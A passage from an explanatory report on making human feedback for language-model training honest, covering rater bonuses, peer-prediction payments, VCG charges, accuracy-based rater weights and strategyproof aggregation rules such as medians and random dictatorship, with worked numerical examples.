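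Other changes helped more in the factuality study. Raters working without AI assistance improved from 75.1 percent accuracy in the first round of experiments to 82.7 percent in the third, when they had more practice. In the second round, showing raters search results and selected evidence raised accuracy on difficult examples from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Many of the original mistakes therefore seem to have come from a lack of skill or information, which a bonus can't fix.

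Neither study concerned preference comparisons, and both may have attracted people who were already making an effort. Bonuses could help more on projects like Bulba Experts, where contractors submitted gibberish. Even there, some of the benefit might come from checking the work, since a company that can identify spammers can dismiss them.

### Paying raters according to one another's answers

Peer prediction is a way to pay for honesty when nobody knows the right answer. The company pays each rater according to how their ratings relate to other raters'. It can't simply reward agreement, because raters could then all get paid by always choosing the first response shown.

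*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes earlier methods of rewarding raters for honesty. The first required the designer to know exactly what raters believed beforehand. A later one, Bayesian truth serum, asked raters to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. The paper's own method for comparisons asks each rater for only one choice.

Suppose rater 1 compares answers A and B. The company also finds a rater 2 who compared a third answer, C, with B, and a rater 3 who compared C with A. It then pays rater 1 as follows:

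| Rater 2 chose | Rater 3 chose | Payment if rater 1 chose A | Payment if rater 1 chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +$2 | −$2 |
| C over B | C over A | $0 | $0 |
| B over C | A over C | $0 | $0 |
| B over C | C over A | −$2 | +$2 |

If rater 1 prefers A after reading both answers, that is some evidence that A is good and B is bad. Rater 1 might then expect another person to choose C over B 62 percent of the time, but C over A only 38 percent of the time. Choosing A would earn an average of 2 × (0.62 − 0.38), or 48 cents, while choosing B would lose 48 cents. The company can add $2 to every payment so that nobody owes money. If all three raters always click the first answer shown, or all click at random, rater 1 earns nothing on average.

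Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a rater's best response when the other raters are honest. If all raters follow the same rule, no stable arrangement pays more than honesty, although they would earn just as much if they all reversed every answer. Raters might earn more by coordinating to follow different rules, but the researchers think this coordination is unlikely to happen naturally.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75 percent of these people would have earned money for reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Someone who answered at random while the rest were honest would also have earned less. But up to a quarter of the people would have earned nothing or lost money by being honest, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a group with similar backgrounds.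 The researchers calculated the payments from existing data, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to them.

### Paying for a shared bias

Peer prediction can penalize an honest rater whose colleagues share a bias. Suppose answer A is long and wrong, B is short and right, and C is in between. If raters 2 and 3 always prefer longer answers, they will choose C over B and A over C. Rater 1 then earns $2 for choosing A, the wrong answer, and loses $2 for choosing B, the right one.

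The guarantee assumes that raters' judgments don't depend on who they are. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judging the quality of chatbot answers, but not for political opinions. Someone whose tastes differ from most people's might earn more by hiding them.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, identifies a related assumption, that all participants start with the same beliefs, as the biggest practical barrier. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs. That is little help to a company with a panel of ten doctors, and steering is most likely to be worthwhile on a panel like that.

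Expert checks can also reward people for imitating the checker. As part of its screening of raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI had its researchers grade the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. This suited Coyne's extension model, in which raters extend the developer's own judgment. If a company wanted the public's judgment instead, the same screening would exclude some of the people it needed.

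### When a bonus would deter steering

A bonus gives a manipulator more to lose. In the skeptics' payoff test, steering would then be worthwhile only if

I × V > p × L + B × d

As before, I is the rater's influence, V is the value of the change, and p × L is the expected loss of future work. B is the bonus, and d is how much the rater's lies reduce the chance of earning it.

If d is zero, no bonus is large enough to deter the lies. Careful liars can make d zero by lying consistently on repeated comparisons or, when the company uses golden questions, by lying only about debatable matters.

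Peer prediction does better on this point. In the example, lying turns an expected gain of 48 cents into an expected loss of 48 cents, so each lie costs the rater 96 cents and fifty lies about investment would cost $48. A cryptocurrency owner with an influence of 0.001 who valued the change at $5,000 would gain only $5 by lying, so the payments would deter the owner. But a doctor on a panel of ten who valued a change at $10,000 would gain $1,000. To deter the doctor from telling 50 lies, the company would have to raise the largest payment from $2 to about $42 per comparison.

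Lies cost raters the least on close questions, where they also do the most damage. If rater 1 expects others to choose C over B 51 percent of the time and C over A 49 percent of the time, a lie costs only 8 cents. Fifty such lies cost $4, less than the cryptocurrency owner would gain.

These calculations extend the method beyond what Chen and colleagues claim for it. They assume in their model that raters care only about their payments, and say that it leaves out people who want to distort the ranking.

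### Charging groups for their influence

Sun and colleagues designed payments for groups that do care about the resulting model, such as hospitals that adapt one together. Their rule comes from auction theory, where economists call it the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. The provider charges each group for the harm its participation does to the others:

payment = others' total value if the provider trained without the group − others' total value from the actual model

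(Sun and colleagues also subtract a penalty from both totals for moving the model away from its starting point, which this explanation leaves out.)

The simulated group that doubled its claimed size gained 2.49 in value, while the other two groups' value fell from 5.89 to 1.14. The first part of the payment doesn't depend on what the group reports, so the group's bill would have risen by the full 4.75 that the others lost, leaving it 2.26 worse off than if it had told the truth.

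Under this rule, each group does best by being honest about its size and preferences, whatever the others report. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training methods, any other rule that achieves this without ever paying the groups must charge them at least as much. They tested the payments with two groups and versions of Llama 2. Honesty gave the first group the best result in every case, although the tests included only two kinds of lie.

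The main practical drawback is the extra computing. The provider has to train another model for every group to find out what would have happened without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use versions of the model saved during the main training run, which takes almost no extra computing but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra training runs early, which keeps the guarantee but means the provider may sometimes owe a group money.

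The rule protects against a group that lies alone. It works only if the provider wants to maximize the groups' total value, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which focuses on the least satisfied participant. It also assumes that everyone would exchange money for a better model at the same rate. That may be roughly true of departments in one company, but a poor clinic might understate its needs because it couldn't afford the bill.

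### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider payments complicated to administer and reward raters with influence instead. In each round, raters state the probability that answer A is better than B. The company trains the model on a weighted average of their reports, then observes which answers its customers prefer. It updates each rater's weight by this formula:

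new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Scoring raters by squared error penalizes exaggeration. If a rater thinks customers have a 70 percent chance of preferring A, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

Hao and Duan choose α, which sets how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence, according to the number of raters and rounds. With five raters and 100 rounds, α is about 0.12. By the last round, a rater with an average error of 0.1 would have about 11 times the weight of one with an average error of 0.3. At one round a week, 100 rounds take almost two years. By the end of a typical six-week contract, the better rater would have only about 1.7 times the weight, even with α raised to suit the smaller number of rounds.

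Hao and Duan prove that raters do best by being honest and that, over time, the weighted average becomes about as accurate as the best single rater. They checked this in simulations with randomly generated preferences. The proof assumes that raters want as much weight as possible, but a manipulator wants weight in order to influence the result. The cryptocurrency owner could gain weight by rating recipes accurately, then use it when giving false ratings about investment.

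The method also treats customers' preferences as the truth. Hao and Duan's rule would probably have shifted weight from the expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update to raters who enjoyed flattery.

### Users and the public

These payments are all hard to use with people who rate answers for free, because a company can't plant test questions among users' own prompts or expect users to judge the same answers twice. If it paid for good ratings anyway, people would have a reason to open accounts just to collect the money, which could increase gaming for pay.

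Cai and Li's method needs no payments. It estimates how attentive users are from their choices between two models, and the company trains only on labels from the attentive ones. This removes careless ratings but gives no one a new reason to be honest.

Payments suit public consultations even less well. If a company asks people how a model should treat a political controversy, paying them to agree with each other would reward people with minority views for hiding them. Charging them for influence, as in Sun and colleagues' scheme, would discourage people with little money from saying how much they care. A company that wants honest answers from the public therefore needs a way to combine those answers that works without payments.

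## Aggregation rules under which lying does not pay, and what they cost

In an earlier example, one rater thought an answer deserved a 3 out of 10 and two others gave it a 6. The first rater lowered the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this lie fails if the company uses the median, or middle rating, instead of the average. The median is 6 whether the first rater reports 3 or 0.

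The same holds for any number of raters. Someone whose true rating is below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which pushes the result further from what they want. The median is therefore strategyproof without any payments or checks, as long as raters want the result to be close to their own rating.

Each rater must also have only one account. If the first rater opens two more accounts and reports 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3. Conitzer and colleagues treat protection against extra accounts as a separate property, one that matters for online votes.

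### From one scale to several

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules are strategyproof on a single scale, as the median is, a result summarized in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026). Suppose raters are less satisfied the further the final rating moves from their ideal in either direction. A rule that treats all raters alike, and never picks a final rating that everyone would agree to change, is then strategyproof only if it takes the median of the real ratings and some fixed, made-up ones. For example, a cautious developer could add two zeros to ratings of 3, 6 and 6, which would make the median 3, the lowest real rating.

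Chatbot answers differ in many ways at once, such as length, warmth and caution, and the median can be extended to several scales in more than one way. The simplest is to take a separate median on each scale. This coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof if raters want the result to be as close as possible to their ideal point. Jia proves that, under some further conditions, every strategyproof rule that treats raters alike must work in much the same way, picking a fixed rank (such as the middle one) on each scale.

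Jia also calculates how much the coordinate-wise median can increase the total distance between the result and the raters' ideals. The total is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the smallest possible total. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower multiple for every number of raters and scales.

A rule can stay within this limit and still produce a useless answer. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, give an example about dividing a budget, which also works for dividing an answer. Suppose three raters are dividing an answer about a drug among its benefits, side effects and price, and each wants the whole answer to cover a different topic. On every topic, two raters want 0 and one wants 1, so the median for each topic is 0 and the answer is blank. The total distance from the raters' ideals is 3, only 22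 percent more than the 2.45 for an equal split.

Groups can also manipulate the coordinate-wise median. If the first two raters both ask for half benefits and half side effects, they get that mix. Each ends up 0.71 from their ideal instead of 1, while the third rater's distance rises from 1 to 1.22.

### Choosing between whole answers

The median does less to prevent lying when the developer uses ratings to choose between answers. Suppose one rater thinks answer A deserves a 7 and answer B a 6. The other two raters give A a 4 and a 5, and B a 4 and an 8. If the first rater is honest, the medians are 5 for A and 6 for B, so B wins. If the first rater wants A to win and gives B a 0 instead, B's median falls to 4 and A wins.

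The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that it is hard to make a voting rule strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by lying. Suppose voters can rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule picks one winner without using chance. The rule is then strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets their favorite. The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two options. Gibbard later showed that allowing chance helps only a little, because a strategyproof rule must then be a lottery over rules that either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

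*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies these theorems to model training. Suppose ten raters each have a different favorite answer, which is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. An eleventh answer is worth 0.99 to each of them, so it is the best choice, with a total value of 9.9. A dictator would choose their own favorite, for a total of about 1. Picking the dictator at random doesn't help, because the eleventh answer is nobody's favorite. A rule limited to two fixed answers might include the eleventh by luck, but with enough possible answers it will usually leave that answer out.

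The paper proves that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare (the model's total value to the raters). With ten raters that is a tenth, and the guarantee gets worse as the developer consults more people.

The 99.9 percent loss of value under a strategyproof method is a worst case and need not be typical. It requires a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their favorite, while each person's favorite is nearly worthless to everyone else. Under the theorem, raters can also rank the answers in any order. Jia's much milder limit of 1.55 is possible because it assumes that raters want the result to be close to an ideal point.

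### A median of what raters value

The same paper proposes a method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which also restricts the preferences raters can have. As in the earlier examples, the method describes each rater by weights on features such as brevity and warmth. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices.

The developer first estimates each rater's weights and a range of plausible values around them. For every combination of plausible values, the developer then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. The developer scores each candidate model by its value under the least favorable set of medians and picks the model with the highest score. This pessimism keeps the developer from choosing a model whose apparent advantage depends on a poorly estimated weight.

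Suppose the developer knows the following weights exactly and can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

| | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Rater 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rater 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both medians are positive, so the model gives brief, warm answers. Rater 1 prefers colder ones. If the developer added up the weights, rater 1 could claim a warmth weight of −1.2, which would make the sum negative and the answers cold. The same lie would leave the median at 0.5, so the answers would stay warm. Only the sign of each median affects the result, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

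This works only if the developer can set each feature independently. If warm answers were always longer, a rater who liked both brevity and warmth might pretend to dislike brevity to get a warmer answer. The paper rules this out by assuming that possible models can produce every combination of feature values within the allowed ranges, which is a strong assumption for chatbots.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels, and a lie can sometimes exploit the errors in those estimates. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. The paper proves that, with high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most

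constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of labels from each rater, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. κ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the models the developer could choose. The comparisons have to be informative about every possible model, not just the best one, because a lie could push training toward any of them. Quadrupling the number of labels per rater would halve the limit.

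### Two sources of lost welfare

The method can fall short of the best model for two reasons. The first is that the median ignores how strongly people feel. The paper's upper bound on this loss is roughly proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of raters, so quadrupling the number of raters halves the bound.

The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 70 percent of people have a warmth weight of −0.1 and 30 percent have a weight of 1. The average is 0.23, so warm answers would produce more total value. But the median is −0.1 however many people the developer asks, so the method would choose cold answers.

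The second loss comes from errors in estimating the weights. Its upper limit is proportional to k√(d/n), again leaving out how informative the comparisons are, so the limit grows with the number of raters unless each provides more labels. A developer who goes from 10 raters to 40 needs 16 times as many labels from each person to keep the limit unchanged, or 64 times as many in total. The actual losses could be much smaller than these limits.

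The method's guarantee at least concerns the model that raters end up with. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead defines a rule as truthful if honest workers gain more long-term influence or pay. Like Hao and Duan's weights, such a rule would not deter someone willing to give up influence later to change the model now.

### Voting on each question or following a random rater

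*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers another way around the impossibility theorems, based on its proof that honest voting is best when each vote affects only its own question. Under its voting-by-issues rules, the developer can use different rules for different questions, such as a simple majority for recipes and a two-thirds majority for medical advice, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Raters can't exaggerate how much they want an answer, because they state only which one they want.

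In a random dictatorship, the developer picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater prefers. The developer must set each rater's chance of selection before collecting ratings, because otherwise raters might lie to improve their chances.

The paper proves that a single model can match the random dictatorship's average effect on every rater, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by varying its answers. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, for example, the model could give A about 73 percent of the time. The developer therefore doesn't need to hold a lottery whenever someone uses the chatbot.

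Random dictatorship can be a poor compromise. If all 100 raters care equally, always giving A is better for the group than flipping a coin. Random dictatorship gives A with probability 0.73, so it achieves only 46 percent of this improvement, or (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5). A majority vote achieves all of it and is also strategyproof, but it never gives the other 27 raters the answer they prefer. Neither rule takes into account whether those 27 care much more than the majority.

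The paper proves that a random dictatorship can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This can happen when a few people very strongly prefer one outcome and almost everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, as with the students who needed information about Pell Grants.

The losses were smaller when the researchers applied the rule to real choices. They estimated each person's preferences from their choices, gave everyone an equal chance of selection, and compared the result with the model that would produce the most total welfare. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The last column shows how often a person's estimated preferences correctly predicted choices held back from the estimate.

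| Choices about | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Where to send donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The rule lost more welfare where people disagreed more. The chatbot result, the most relevant here, covers 2,387 people in five countries. The food result comes from only 19 people. For self-driving cars, the estimated preferences predicted choices only slightly better than a coin flip, so some of the apparent disagreement may be estimation error.

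The 26 percent welfare loss is relative to an ideal method with exact information about how strongly everyone feels. Ordinary RLHF, which already works much like copying a random rater, also falls short of that ideal, so a developer who switched from it to a random dictatorship wouldn't necessarily lose 26 percent. The paper also found that the random dictatorship produced the smallest differences in welfare between people when choices were highly consistent. The experiments did not include majority voting.

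### Robustness without honesty, and honesty without robustness

The median also protects against accidental errors, which makes it a tool of robust statistics. If a rater means to type 6 and types 0, the median barely changes. Suppose honest ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. If 10 percent of raters report 0 instead, the average falls by 0.6 points and the median by about 0.3. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* similarly compares the use of less manipulable voting rules in training to robust statistics.

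But a rule can be strategyproof without being robust. If the developer uses the lowest rating as the result, nobody gains by lying. A rater who wants a higher result can't raise it above someone else's lower rating, and the rater with the lowest rating already has the result they want. Yet one careless 0 determines the result. Jia notes that, on a scale without limits, one report can move the result arbitrarily far.

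The geometric median has the opposite weakness, in that a single rater can gain by lying. It is the point with the smallest total distance from all the reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which every rater pulls equally hard toward their own report. No group smaller than half the raters can move the result wherever it likes, which is why researchers who study secure machine learning often use it.

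Suppose three raters place their ideals on two scales. The first rater's ideal is (0, 3.46), the second's is (0, 0), and the third's is extremely far along the first scale. If everyone is honest, the geometric median is about (1, 1.73), which is 2 units from the first rater's ideal. If the first rater instead reports (0, 5.20), the median moves to about (1.5, 2.60), which is 1.73 units from that ideal. Exaggerating on the second scale helps the first rater by changing the direction in which they pull the result. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0) whether or not the first rater lies.

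| Rule | Can one rater gain by lying? | Can one rater move the result arbitrarily far? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric median | Yes, with two or more scales | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | No | No |
| Lowest rating | No | Yes |

(The answers assume an unlimited scale, at least three raters, and raters who want the result close to their ideal.)

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, there is no limit on how many times closer to their ideal a liar can bring the geometric median. A large gain requires an unusual situation, however, in which the rater's ideal is in a very specific place. With many raters whose opinions follow a smooth spread, the possible gain depends on how lopsided that spread is. With two scales, the limit on the gain is

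(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1

Λ is the other reports' resistance to a small push in the direction where it is strongest, divided by their resistance in the direction where it is weakest. If resistance is equal in all directions, Λ is 1 and the limit is zero. If Λ is 4, honesty leaves the result at most 25 percent further from the rater's ideal than the best lie would.

The incentive is therefore greatest when opinion is much more polarized on one issue than on others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could become a vicious cycle. Raters who emphasize the polarized issue make the reports look even more polarized, which gives others more reason to do the same. They suggest reducing every rater's influence on polarized issues, but leave open how to find the right adjustment in general.

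### Comparing a certain loss with a possible one

A developer pays for a strategyproof rule whether or not anyone would have lied. Suppose the rule reduces welfare by a fraction c, and manipulation of the alternative would reduce it by a fraction h with probability q. The strategyproof rule is better on average if

q × h > c

In Sun and colleagues' simulation, a group that doubled its claimed size reduced total welfare by about a third. If a random dictatorship would reduce welfare by 26 percent, as it did for chatbot answers, it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a lie is above 80 percent. With the 15.7 percent loss from the kidney data, the threshold is 48 percent. These figures come from different settings, so they only illustrate the comparison. If the alternative is ordinary RLHF, which already loses some of the same welfare, switching to a random dictatorship loses less, so the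 threshold is lower.

Only manipulation that the rule would prevent should count toward h. That excludes the cryptocurrency owner and the doctor with a financial interest in a treatment, since these theorems don't cover raters who are asked to judge accuracy but pursue their own interests. Strategyproof rules are more useful when the developer wants to know what people prefer, as in a public consultation or when several hospitals share a model. In these settings, exaggeration is the main worry, and developers can hardly check how strongly people feel.

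Some strategyproof rules also sacrifice much less than others. A company that collects ratings on a single scale can switch from averages to medians with almost no loss. But a company that wants to serve many people with different tastes, and knows their preferences fairly well, could lose a lot by ignoring how strongly they feel.

### If raters are only careless or biased

When all raters would give the same answer if they took enough care, a strategyproof rule has no conflict to resolve. How much precision is lost by using one anyway depends on the rule. If ratings vary around the right value in a bell curve, a developer needs about 57 percent more of them for a median to be as precise as an average. The median might still be worth using if a few careless raters give wildly wrong scores, because these affect the average much more.

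A random dictatorship is more wasteful. If all raters agree that A is better but 20 percent of labels are mistakes, a model that copies a random label gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. A majority vote among 100 raters would almost never choose the wrong answer.

Pessimistic Median of MLEs also loses precision when all raters want the same thing. Ignoring how strongly raters feel no longer causes a loss, but the upper bound on estimation error is still multiplied by the number of raters. With ten raters, the bound is about 32 times as large as if one rater had supplied all the labels, leaving out logarithmic terms and differences in how informative the comparisons are. The actual loss could be much smaller.

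Strategyproof rules do not protect against shared bias. If most raters sincerely prefer a long, wrong answer, it wins a majority vote without anyone lying. Similarly, if most ratings are too high, the median is too high.

These rules also can't help if raters have no real preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings measure genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them.
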